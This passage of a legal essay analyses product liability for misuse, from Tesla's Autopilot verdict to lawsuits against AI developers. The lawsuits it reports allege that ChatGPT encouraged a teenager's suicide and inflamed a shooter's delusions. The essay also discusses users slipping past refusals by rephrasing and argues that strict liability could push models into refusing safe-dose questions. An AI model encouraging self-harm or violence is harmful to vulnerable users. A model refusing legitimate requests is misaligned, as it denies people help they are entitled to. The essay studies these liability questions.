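On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which adjusts the car's speed to traffic and steers it within its lane. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing about 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

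McGee had misused Autopilot before the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which let the main claims go to trial, describes 23 "strikeouts" in his three months of ownership, in which Autopilot shut itself off because he was inattentive. To get around them, he would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had logged his earlier behaviour but had not restricted his use in any significant way.

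The plaintiffs did not argue that Tesla should have prevented McGee from dropping his phone. Their theory was that Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop paying attention and that Tesla had left out safeguards against this. They pointed to three gaps:

- **Location.** The owner's manual said that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on anywhere with suitable lane markings, including this two-lane country road. Cadillac's rival system worked only on approved roads. Federal accident investigators had recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other makers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.
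- **Driver monitoring.** The car judged attention mainly by sensing hands on the wheel. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed that Tesla should disable the steering feature for a week after three forced shut-offs.
- **Warning and braking.** The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash, and Tesla (2025) repeated the argument at length after the trial. His hands had been on the wheel for the last twenty seconds and his foot was on the accelerator. He admitted that he would have stopped if he had looked up, and that he knew the car was not self-driving. Tesla also argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions, and that Florida law judges a design by the technology of its day. It said that more than 70 models then had some form of driver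 assistance and only one restricted where drivers could use it. Tesla said the sensors had detected the Tahoe through a background program that collected data for future features and had no control over the brakes. It added that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for objects that weren't there, and the car behind might hit it.

Causation was the plaintiffs' weak point. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, believed that Autopilot makes drivers complacent. But she conceded that no specific study showed Tesla drivers with Autopilot reaching for dropped objects more often than drivers without driver assistance, and that it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done without it. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury decide causation. She held that an injury can have several legal causes if each is substantial, and that McGee's admission of fault did not make him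 the only cause. McGee had also testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision and to stop for a parked vehicle.

The two sides also described the misuse differently. Tesla described it as driving without looking at the road, a danger it considered too obvious to need a warning. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she doubted that this was obvious to everyone, given the product's name and the claims Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had made about it. As in *Moran*, the broader description helped the plaintiffs. Under it, the jury could also see McGee's carelessness as something the product made more likely, which is a stronger case than one where a product merely fails to stop a careless person.

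The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share came to $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

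*Benavides* produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla had done better in earlier cases. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025), the driver in the first trial over such a crash had been drinking and was himself a plaintiff, and the jury found Tesla blameless. *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a victim who had nothing to do with the car. That may have mattered a good deal, because jurors who blame a reckless driver can deny him money without leaving an innocent person uncompensated.

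In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised nothing new (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July, business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cap the punitive award at three times the compensatory damages, which would cut it from $200 million to about $128 million.

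The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed. Until there is one, the verdict is evidence of how a jury may decide a case about a misused automated product. It does not bind other judges, and the appeals court could reduce the punitive award and leave the finding on misuse in place.

### Should the maker pay for predictable carelessness?

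Judge Calabresi, who wrote the federal opinion in *Liriano*, had made one of the main arguments for such results while he was still a law professor. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposed that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, applies the idea to misuse in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*. Any one user can be careful on a given day, but among millions of users, some will certainly be tired, distracted or foolish, and some will mean harm. He tells a story about an aircraft, possibly the B-52 bomber, whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they landed. Blaming the pilots changed nothing, but adding a small rubber wheel to one lever solved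 the problem.

The second step is that liability differs from a ban. A railway that must pay for the crops its sparks set alight can go on running trains if they are worth more than the crops. It will raise its fares a little and look for cheap ways to stop the fires. If bargaining cost nothing, the railway and the farmer would strike the same deal whichever of them the law made bear the loss. Bargaining does cost something, so the law should put the loss on the party with the cheapest remedy. Wentworth concludes that for a mass-market product, this will usually be the manufacturer, since only the manufacturer can change every unit at once.

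His main real-world example is workers' compensation. American law once left most injured factory workers to bear their own losses. Reformers then made employers pay a fixed sum for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault, and in exchange workers gave up the right to sue for more. Employers fitted guards, wrote safety rules and enforced them, and accident rates fell. The example supports the claim that whoever pays for injuries looks for ways to prevent them. It is weaker evidence about products, because employers can watch and discipline their workers, but manufacturers usually can't watch or discipline their customers.

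Wentworth was replying to a reader who had called manufacturer liability for misuse "an absurd overreach" that ignores users' agency. One commenter on the post refined that objection by distinguishing carelessness from malice. A single design change can spare millions of people constant care, the commenter argued, but it takes no effort to refrain from using a product to hurt someone, and a malicious user will work around whatever the designer does. Another argued that the potential victim can often prevent the harm most cheaply, since it costs less to lock up an heirloom than to make a backpack that cannot carry stolen ones. That commenter preferred to hold manufacturers to a list of reasonable precautions, which would leave users and victims with a reason to take their own. Wentworth conceded part of the point about malice. He would let the manufacturer recover what it paid from the deliberate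 wrongdoer, so that it bears the loss only when that person cannot pay.

In *Benavides*, the business groups base their objection on incentives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) accepts that some drivers will misuse any safety feature, and argues that this is a reason against liability. The plaintiffs claimed that the car needed location limits and a camera monitoring the driver because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla might therefore have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance, although such features could prevent many deaths. The groups call this result an "innovation tax". They add that juries judge older designs by current equipment, and that safety engineers and regulators are better placed to weigh the trade-offs.

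Hindsight is a real problem, and Florida's rule about the technology of the time exists to counter it. The innovation argument is less convincing on these facts. New features can encourage new mistakes, and nothing in *Larsen* or *Barker* excuses a manufacturer from considering them. The jury also accounted for the driver's responsibility, assigning McGee twice Tesla's share of the blame. The objection is strongest against the $200 million in punitive damages. Wentworth agrees with Tesla's defenders about these, because they turn a price that a company can choose to pay into something close to a ban. His scheme would have no punitive damages, but manufacturers would pay for far more accidents, and victims would not have to prove a defect.

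No US court has gone that far. *Moran*, *LeBouef* and *Liriano* fit the cheapest-preventer argument because the missing precaution was a few words of warning. In *Robinson* the employer could have prevented the injury more cheaply than the manufacturer, by not altering the gate. The hard cases will be those in which several parties could have prevented the harm cheaply and none did. Wentworth would apply the reasoning for cars to AI companies and hold them liable for fabricated answers and faked reports, but what the developer of a general-purpose model can foresee is harder to establish than what a car maker knows about drivers.

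### The dosing assistant

Nobody intended a nurse to act on a dose that no professional had reviewed. Under the test in *Evans*, that might have ended the patient's claim, but since *Barker* it does not. A busy nurse who trusts a number on a screen is at least as predictable as a driver who trusts Autopilot, and the integrator made the mistake more likely by removing the message that asked for a review. The integrator could still ask the jury to put part of the blame on the hospital that employs the nurse, but it could not reduce the award for the patient's own fault, because the patient did nothing wrong. The developer would cite *Robinson* and argue that another company had removed the safeguard. The patient would reply that, under *Liriano*, a bypassed safeguard does not excuse a missing warning.

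## What a general-purpose developer can be expected to foresee

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list its likely misuses the way a ladder's designers can, because the model has no single intended use. Ladder designers can expect that someone will stand on the top rung or set the feet on soft ground. But people ask the same model to draft a wedding speech, check a contract and explain a pain in the chest, and the developer markets it for that range of uses. Ramakrishnan compares such models with narrow AI. A company that trains a model for one job has to consider only misuse in that job, while a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses and modifications that its developer will find them far harder to anticipate.

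In a lawsuit, the injured person can argue that every developer knows people will trust wrong answers and that a few will use the model to hurt others. The developer can argue that nobody could have predicted this user, this question and this reply. Usually both will be right, so the result may depend on whether the court adopts the general or the specific description of the risk.

### Broad and narrow descriptions of the same risk

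*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines the problem for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. It covers negligence, not product liability, but how the risk is described matters in both, as the cologne dispute in *Moran* showed.

Foreseeability can come up three times in a negligence case. The judge may consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. The jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding whether the injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness, a requirement called proximate cause.

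Juries describe the danger fairly broadly when they judge carelessness. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. When deciding proximate cause, juries look more closely at what actually happened, and the plaintiff may lose if the kind of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected.

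The states differ most over duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding it. Most other states do, and most of their courts ask whether the particular plaintiff's injury or risk was foreseeable. Only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created a general category of danger. A judge who takes the narrower, plaintiff-specific view can dismiss a case before a jury hears it. Kentucky moved towards the broader view in 2013, and Abungu reports that this was mainly to stop judges from dismissing so many claims.

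Abungu illustrates the difference with a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under the narrow view, the developer might win a dismissal by arguing that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. Abungu would have judges ask instead whether the injury belongs to a broad category, such as any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The patient's family would easily meet that test, but they would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness led to the death.

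Abungu's justification is that developers choose to build systems they cannot fully predict. They could use simpler models that people can follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more. Other scholars treat the opacity of AI as a reason for caution about blame. Yavar Bathaee, for example, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what the system's own builders cannot. Abungu objects that this lets developers benefit from an uncertainty they created.

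Abungu's argument is weakest on what developers could have used instead. Nobody can draft a contract with a decision tree, so a developer that had chosen one would not have had a general-purpose model to sell. Abungu accepts that simpler models are less capable, and replies that a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it. His argument shows that developers release these models knowing that some behaviour will surprise them, which is a good reason not to let them plead surprise at the start of a case. But it gives a jury little help in deciding what a careful developer would have done differently. And for a general-purpose model, the category of misuse excludes almost nothing. Nearly every suit over a bodily injury would pass the duty stage, as Abungu intends, and the parties would fight over care and causation instead.

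California has taken a smaller step in the same direction. A 2025 statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Evidence of what the developer expected

A court deciding what a developer should have foreseen must look at what the developer knew or should have known at the time. Most of the evidence of this comes from the developer itself.

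Advertising and documentation are the best evidence of intended use. OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT Health, which Ramakrishnan cites as an example of a chatbot that helps consumers think through questions about their own health. Having introduced it, the company could hardly call a question about symptoms an unintended use of its technology. Documents that restrict a product's use give the maker only limited protection. Tesla was held liable in *Benavides* despite the limits in its manual.

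A developer's usage policy can be used against it as evidence of what it foresaw, because a company cannot forbid a use it has never thought of. Anthropic's rule on reviewing medication advice shows that someone at the company anticipated that a customer's software might suggest a dose and a reader might act on it unchecked. More specific rules support a stronger inference, while a general ban on illegal activity shows little more than an awareness that some people break the law.

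Proof that the developer foresaw a misuse does not by itself prove fault. A policy against the misuse is also a precaution, and the developer will offer it as evidence of care. The jury must still decide whether a reasonable company would have done more, for instance by checking whether customers obeyed. If the developer did nothing despite knowing that many customers ignored the policy, having the policy may hurt its case more than having none would.

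Companies could respond by writing vaguer policies. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes some of the incentive to do so, because a plaintiff cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. A court may still admit the improvement to show that it was feasible, if the company disputes this. The rule does not protect policies already in force when the injury occurred.

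Developers also test their models for dangerous behaviour before release. In 2023 leading AI companies publicly promised the White House that they would test for misuse, including ways a system might make weapons easier to obtain. California and New York now require the developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against the misuse of highly dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic announced a new model in June 2026, it warned that, without safeguards, the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". A company that has published such a warning can't later claim that cyberattacks in general were unforeseeable, though it may still dispute whether a particular attack was foreseeable.

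Ramakrishnan worries that this may discourage testing. A company that investigates a risk can point to its diligence, but it also creates a record that plaintiffs can use to show it knew of the risk. If the record is bad enough, the jury may add punitive damages. Regulators require the makers of many other dangerous products to test them, but put much less pressure on AI developers. Ignorance is not a complete defence, since courts also ask what the company should have known, but a plaintiff will struggle to prove what a test the company never ran would have found.

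After release, complaints and lawsuits add to the evidence of what a developer can foresee. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. The allegation puts OpenAI on notice that people say they have acted on its medical answers, though it doesn't prove that the advice was wrong or that it caused the delay. Courts usually admit evidence of earlier incidents only if they resemble the one on trial, but they tend to require less resemblance when the plaintiff offers the incidents only to show notice. For a model with thousands of uses, lawyers will argue about whether an error in one product gives warning of an error in another.

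A developer can learn from monitoring how particular customers behave, as well as how people behave in general. Tesla's logs of George McGee's inattention counted against it because they showed that the company could see how this driver behaved. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can similarly monitor its customers, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot monitor the copies. The law therefore risks rewarding companies that choose not to monitor. Juries can reduce that risk by asking whether a careful company would have monitored its customers. In Ramakrishnan's example, they should be able to ask this when a user dies by suicide after a conversation with a model and the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of distress.

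### When the user means harm

Careless misuse differs from misuse meant to hurt someone, but the legal starting point is the same. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on physical and emotional harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury must ordinarily take reasonable care. Conduct can fall short of that care because it foreseeably gives another person the chance to do wrong.

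Courts apply this sparingly to companies that merely sell things. The Restatement's commentary, which Ramakrishnan quotes, discusses shops that sell cars and guns. It is somewhat foreseeable that some buyers will drive recklessly or commit crimes, but the Institute thought it would be "troublesome" to send every such claim to a jury without a judge first considering the public interest. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid licences. They have been just as reluctant to impose strict liability. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Supreme Court of Oregon refused to treat selling handguns as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger came from improper use and not from the activity itself. In 2005, Congress passed a statute that blocks most suits against makers and sellers of firearms over crimes committed by other people.

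Courts are less reluctant to hold a seller liable for a buyer's misuse when the seller has reason to distrust that buyer. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father. Missouri's highest court let the mother sue the shop for entrusting a gun to someone it had been warned about, a claim that the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act permits.

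*Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) is closer to the AI case because the seller dealt in information. An online investigation firm sold a man the workplace address of a woman he was obsessed with, and he went there and killed her. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire held that stalking and identity theft are foreseeable enough for an investigator to owe a duty of reasonable care to the person whose details it sells. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would cite the case to argue that supplying information can create a duty to strangers. The developer would reply that an investigator handles a request about a named person, while a model answers millions of requests, few of which identify a victim.

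The required care also grows with the danger. Ramakrishnan ranks three abilities a model might have: carrying out a cyberattack by itself, finding flaws in sophisticated software, and finding flaws in simple software. He argues that releasing a model with the first ability calls for more caution, and a stronger justification, than releasing one with either of the others. He also argues that negligence can cover carelessly entrusting someone with a highly dangerous model, even when the model works as designed.

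### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that the company rushed the underlying model, GPT-4o, to market by cutting months of planned safety evaluation to one week and overruling staff who wanted more time.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court on 25 November 2025. It said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also raised misuse as a defence, arguing that if anything could be called a cause of the death, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company pointed to its terms, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from seeking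 help with self-harm or getting around the safeguards. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". His parents also allege that before he died, OpenAI loosened the model's instructions on conversations about self-harm.

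"Unforeseeable" is the hardest to defend of the five kinds of use OpenAI lists. The company's terms mention minors and self-harm, it trained the model to offer crisis resources, and it says it tested how the model treated users in distress. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote on its website that it had learned over time that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". The date OpenAI learned this could matter a great deal at trial, since knowledge gained after Adam's death would not show what the company should have done before it.

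The argument about bypassed safeguards is stronger. OpenAI could compare a user who evades a model's refusals to the employer who cut a hole in the gate in *Robinson*. But cutting through a machine's shield takes tools and intent, whereas a distressed teenager may get past a refusal by rephrasing a question or continuing to talk. Because California's test for treating misuse as the sole cause of harm is demanding, the defence seems more likely to reduce an award than to defeat the claim. Moen's record of chatbot cases suggests no judge had ruled on this defence by late October 2026.

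### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her *Complaint* also names the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, as a defendant. She alleges that ChatGPT answered his questions before the attack. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reports that she also alleges the chatbot lacked adequate safeguards and "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions.

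The lawsuit against OpenAI over the FSU shooting depends on a broad view of what the company could foresee. According to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the plaintiff argues that ChatGPT, and through it OpenAI, "should have realized" that the combination of the shooter's inputs would lead to mass casualties. In a statement published by Fortune (2026), she said the company "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. An OpenAI spokesman denied wrongdoing.

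In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI described the risk narrowly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. Joshi also disputes OpenAI's separate free speech argument.

Florida's test for duty may help her more than New York's would. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a man hit a buried electric cable with a trenching machine after a power company employee had marked where it was safe to dig. The Supreme Court of Florida said that duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a general "zone of risk" for other people, and that the particular injury matters later, when the jury considers causation. Under that test, OpenAI could owe a duty even if it did not know about one man's plans. But *McCain*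 concerned the company's own mistake, and courts are much more reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate killing. Generally, nobody has a duty to control another person's conduct or warn about it without a special relationship, such as that between a psychotherapist and a patient.

The outcome may depend more on the facts than on the legal test. Many questions that look sinister after an attack look ordinary when someone asks them, and a developer that reported every such user to the police would report many innocent people. Joshi's better argument is that the conversations taken together revealed something that no single question did. To prove it, she would need the full conversations and evidence of what OpenAI's monitoring systems could detect at the time.

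The federal court had not ruled on the motion by 25 October 2026, when Moen last checked, and no later ruling appears to have followed. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reports that Reese Gourley filed a separate suit in August. Florida has also sued OpenAI over safeguards it calls inadequate, and WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* adds that the attorney general's office is conducting a criminal investigation into the gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT. Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have sued the company too.

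### Should a developer pay for every misuse?

Foreseeability is hard to pin down, but Ramakrishnan argues that a court or legislature would go too far if it dropped the requirement and made developers pay for all harm from misuse. He gives three examples. In the first, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. In the second, a model makes it easier to send e-mail, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software to more computers. In the third, a developer supplies a model to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Strict liability would make the developer pay in all three cases, and he doubts that any court would accept that.

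Ramakrishnan's economic argument is that a developer cannot charge for all the good its model does. A good coding tutor benefits its pupils' future employers and customers, who pay the developer nothing. If the developer must pay for all the harm its model makes possible but is paid for only part of the good, it will offer less than society would want. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer to cause harm, its safest course is to have the model refuse, even though most people who ask need the information. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

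Supporters of strict liability, including the law professor Gabriel Weil, reply that governments can subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether to answer medical questions, because each additional answer would still bring the developer only more risk. A subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no government is likely to manage.

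A narrower proposal would confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. He objects that courts have generally refused to apply that rule to sellers of dangerous things, and that dangerous abilities may soon be common. The boundary would also be hard to draw. A court would have to decide whether finding flaws in software is abnormally dangerous, and he thinks it could do so only by weighing risks and benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases.

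The best reply to these arguments is that the developer has more information and control than the victim. A victim knows nothing about how the model behaves, whereas the developer holds the test results, can often see how people use the model, and can add safeguards for every customer at once. On Calabresi's reasoning, the developer is therefore the obvious party to bear the loss. Ramakrishnan concedes much of this and calls the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, by contrast, has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications and never to the underlying model.

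The reply also shows a limit to his claim about foresight. A developer has the most trouble anticipating the countless ordinary misuses, like the coding lesson. It has usually studied the gravest ones, because it has promised to test for them and state law requires it to plan for them. Since it employs people to imagine biological attacks, it can hardly argue that one was unforeseeable.

A developer's control over its model doesn't justify liability for every misuse. Control matters only if the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm, and there may be no way to withhold coding lessons from future thieves without withholding them from everyone else. Where a reasonable safeguard did exist, negligence law can already hold the developer responsible for omitting it. But negligence law doesn't give victims easy access to the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness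 from a clear malfunction, such as a model encouraging a child's suicide. That would not help the victim of a criminal who used a model that worked as its developer intended. Such a victim would have to obtain the developer's records through litigation, and would depend on the developer having kept them. Strict liability would remove that burden, but it would also make developers liable for harms they had no reasonable way to prevent.

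### The dosing assistant

The developer would have trouble claiming that it never expected anyone to act on an unreviewed dose, because its own terms require the review. The reports of decimal-point errors also strengthen the patient's case. The developer would call them too remote because they came from other products, but a misplaced decimal point is the same mistake on an invoice as on a drug chart, and it explains a dose ten times too high. The developer could fairly say that it did not foresee this integrator removing this message, but the broader risk of a customer dropping a safety step that slows its users down looks ordinary. Foreseeability is therefore probably the patient's easiest point against the developer. The patient must still show what a careful developer would have done about the risk, such as warning medical customers about the decimal errors or checking how they used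 the model.

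## When the supplier of a component is liable for the finished product

Foreseeability helps an injured person much less against a company that supplied only a component. A firm that sells bolts by the million can foresee that some customer will build a dangerous machine with them. Under the component parts doctrine, US courts generally won't hold the firm liable for injuries the machine causes unless the bolts were defective or the firm took a substantial part in designing the machine. The doctrine has already come up in AI litigation. In *Garcia*, the judge let the plaintiff pursue Google as a component supplier.

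### Two routes to liability

McArthur Davis worked on a production line in a Memphis factory that made microwave ovens. In 1996 he reached into a metal press to clear scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. The press, made by Komatsu, had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something interrupts it. But another company had laid out the line to the factory owner's specifications, with an unloading robot in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off.

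In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), Davis had sued Komatsu in federal court, and the federal appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state recognised the component parts doctrine. The Tennessee court listed about thirty decisions from other courts, all adopting the doctrine. It took its own version from section 5 of the 1998 Restatement and left the federal court to apply it to Komatsu.

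Section 5 gives an injured person two ways to hold the supplier liable. One is to prove that the component was itself defective and that this defect caused the harm. Fischer (2002), a law professor, cites an old example from the commentary on section 402A, in which a supplier sells raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic. A missing warning also counts as a defect, so a well-made component may still be defective if its seller did not warn of the component's own dangers.

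A supplier can also be liable when nothing is wrong with the component. The injured person must then prove that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the product, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm. According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier might participate by designing a component specifically for the product at the manufacturer's invitation, by helping to change the product so that the component fits, or by playing a large part in choosing which component to use. Building a component to the buyer's specifications isn't enough, and neither is just providing technical service or advice about it.

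The supplier was more deeply involved in *DeLeon v. Commercial Manufacturing* (1983), which the California Supreme Court later discussed at length in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). A factory worker was cleaning a shaker bin when her arm caught in a rotating shaft above it. The factory's owner had installed the shaft, and the danger came from how close it was to the bin. The bin's maker had designed the bin for that spot, and its designer had visited the site without noticing the shaft. A California appeals court sent the case to a jury to decide how much responsibility the maker had for the layout.

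### Why courts protect suppliers

The Restatement's commentary calls it "unjust and inefficient" to hold a supplier liable merely because a customer used a component that was not itself defective in a way that made the finished product defective. Such liability would require the supplier to check designs it had no role in, and to learn enough about each customer's business to review the decisions of the company already responsible for the product.

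In *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment* (1993), Sandra Crossfield's hand caught in the chain and sprocket of a machine for cleaning chitterlings (pig intestines). A jury awarded her $1.25 million against the company that had supplied the chain, but the Eighth Circuit overturned the award. The chain was not defective, and the judges thought that liability would force suppliers to hire experts in machine design to examine systems they had no part in developing. A company that sells chain to many industries would need experts in the machines used in each.

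The manufacturer of the finished product knows better than the component's supplier how the part will be used, so it can usually prevent an accident at lower cost.

The courts' other main worry is insurance, which they return to in the suits over jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon, the largest group of component cases. In the Eighth Circuit's *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), the majority pointed out that each implant sold for at least fifty dollars and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials. It quoted a Hawaii court's view that insuring a safe raw material against every conceivable misuse would be "prohibitively expensive". It also agreed with the Hawaii court that a supplier's ability to foresee the finished product's risk is "irrelevant".

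Some judges have added that holding suppliers liable for every danger they learn about would give them a reason not to ask their customers questions.

These reasons are persuasive for cheap, versatile goods whose seller would have to make a special effort to discover the danger. They are less persuasive when the supplier already knows about the danger or the component has only one use. Most disputed cases depend on one of those two facts.

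### A log splitter and a coffee plant

The Sixth Circuit's *Childress v. Gresen Manufacturing Co.* (1989) was close to the boundary between following a buyer's specifications and designing a part for the buyer's product. Ronald Childress, who split logs for a firewood seller, let go of a log splitter's lever to steady a log. The ram kept moving and caught his thumb. He fell across the machine, could not reach the lever, and lost both legs when the ram forced them against the wedge.

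The hydraulic valve that controlled the ram kept it moving. Gresen had made the valve for LaFont, the splitter's manufacturer, and had added a positioner that held it open after the operator let go. According to Childress's expert, the valve would have stopped the ram without the positioner. Gresen had also altered the positioner to make the ram return by itself. Childress had evidence that LaFont's staff lacked the expertise to write technical specifications for a valve.

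Gresen still won without a trial. The judges accepted that it had met LaFont's requirements, and found that a valve with a positioner was a recognised component, common in forklifts and refuse trucks. LaFont had never asked Gresen for a safety analysis. Gresen knew that the valve was for a log splitter, but the court saw a "marked difference" between knowing what machine a part will go into and anticipating the hazards it may create there. Childress wanted the law to treat the component maker as knowing more about log splitters than the company that made them.

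The court distinguished an earlier Michigan case, *Scott v. Allen Bradley* (1984), in which the maker of a power press switch was liable because the switch itself was flawed. It lacked a guard costing about a dollar that would have made it very hard to trip by accident. The court considered Gresen's valve a sound part that LaFont had misapplied.

This reading seems generous to Gresen, which altered its standard valve for one customer and knew which machine the valve was for. A court applying the Restatement's later commentary might have let a jury decide whether Gresen had designed the valve specifically for LaFont's splitter.

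The result in *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996) is easier to accept. Maxwell House was building a system to recycle the carbon it used for decaffeination at its New Jersey coffee plant. Carbon heated to 1,700 degrees Fahrenheit dropped into a steel tank of cool water. An engineering firm's plans called for three safety devices, including a pipe to divert any overflow. International Sheet Metal, a family firm with fifteen employees, made the tank for $7,400, with the holes the plans required for the devices. Maxwell House decided not to install them and ignored an engineer who pointed out the omission. Gerardo Zaza, an employee, was trying to clear a clog when the tank overflowed and burned more than a fifth of his body.

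New Jersey's highest court held that the tank maker was not liable to him. The maker could not have fitted the devices at its workshop, because one belonged in a chute elsewhere in the system and another could be fitted only after the tank was in place. It also had no experience with such systems, while the buyer had engineers and installers who did.

Under the ruling, a component maker may follow its buyer's specifications unless they are so obviously dangerous that nobody could reasonably follow them. The judges contrasted Zaza's case with an earlier one in which a company had rebuilt a press without safety devices, knowing that the owner was unlikely to add any. There was no evidence that International had reason to expect the same of Maxwell House.

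Three of the seven judges dissented on the duty to warn. They thought a label on the tank would have been feasible and a jury could find it foreseeable that an owner would leave out safety devices. Their reasoning resembles *Liriano*, where a warning about a missing guard cost little compared with redesigning the meat grinder. The majority answered that a sheet-metal firm should not have to investigate whether other companies will complete a system properly.

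### Teflon in the jaw

DuPont knew much more about its customer's plans than the tank maker did. In the late 1960s, Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, invented an implant material made partly from Teflon. He later founded Vitek, which used the material to replace the cushioning surface of the jaw joint. One side of the implant had a layer of Teflon film to protect it from wear.

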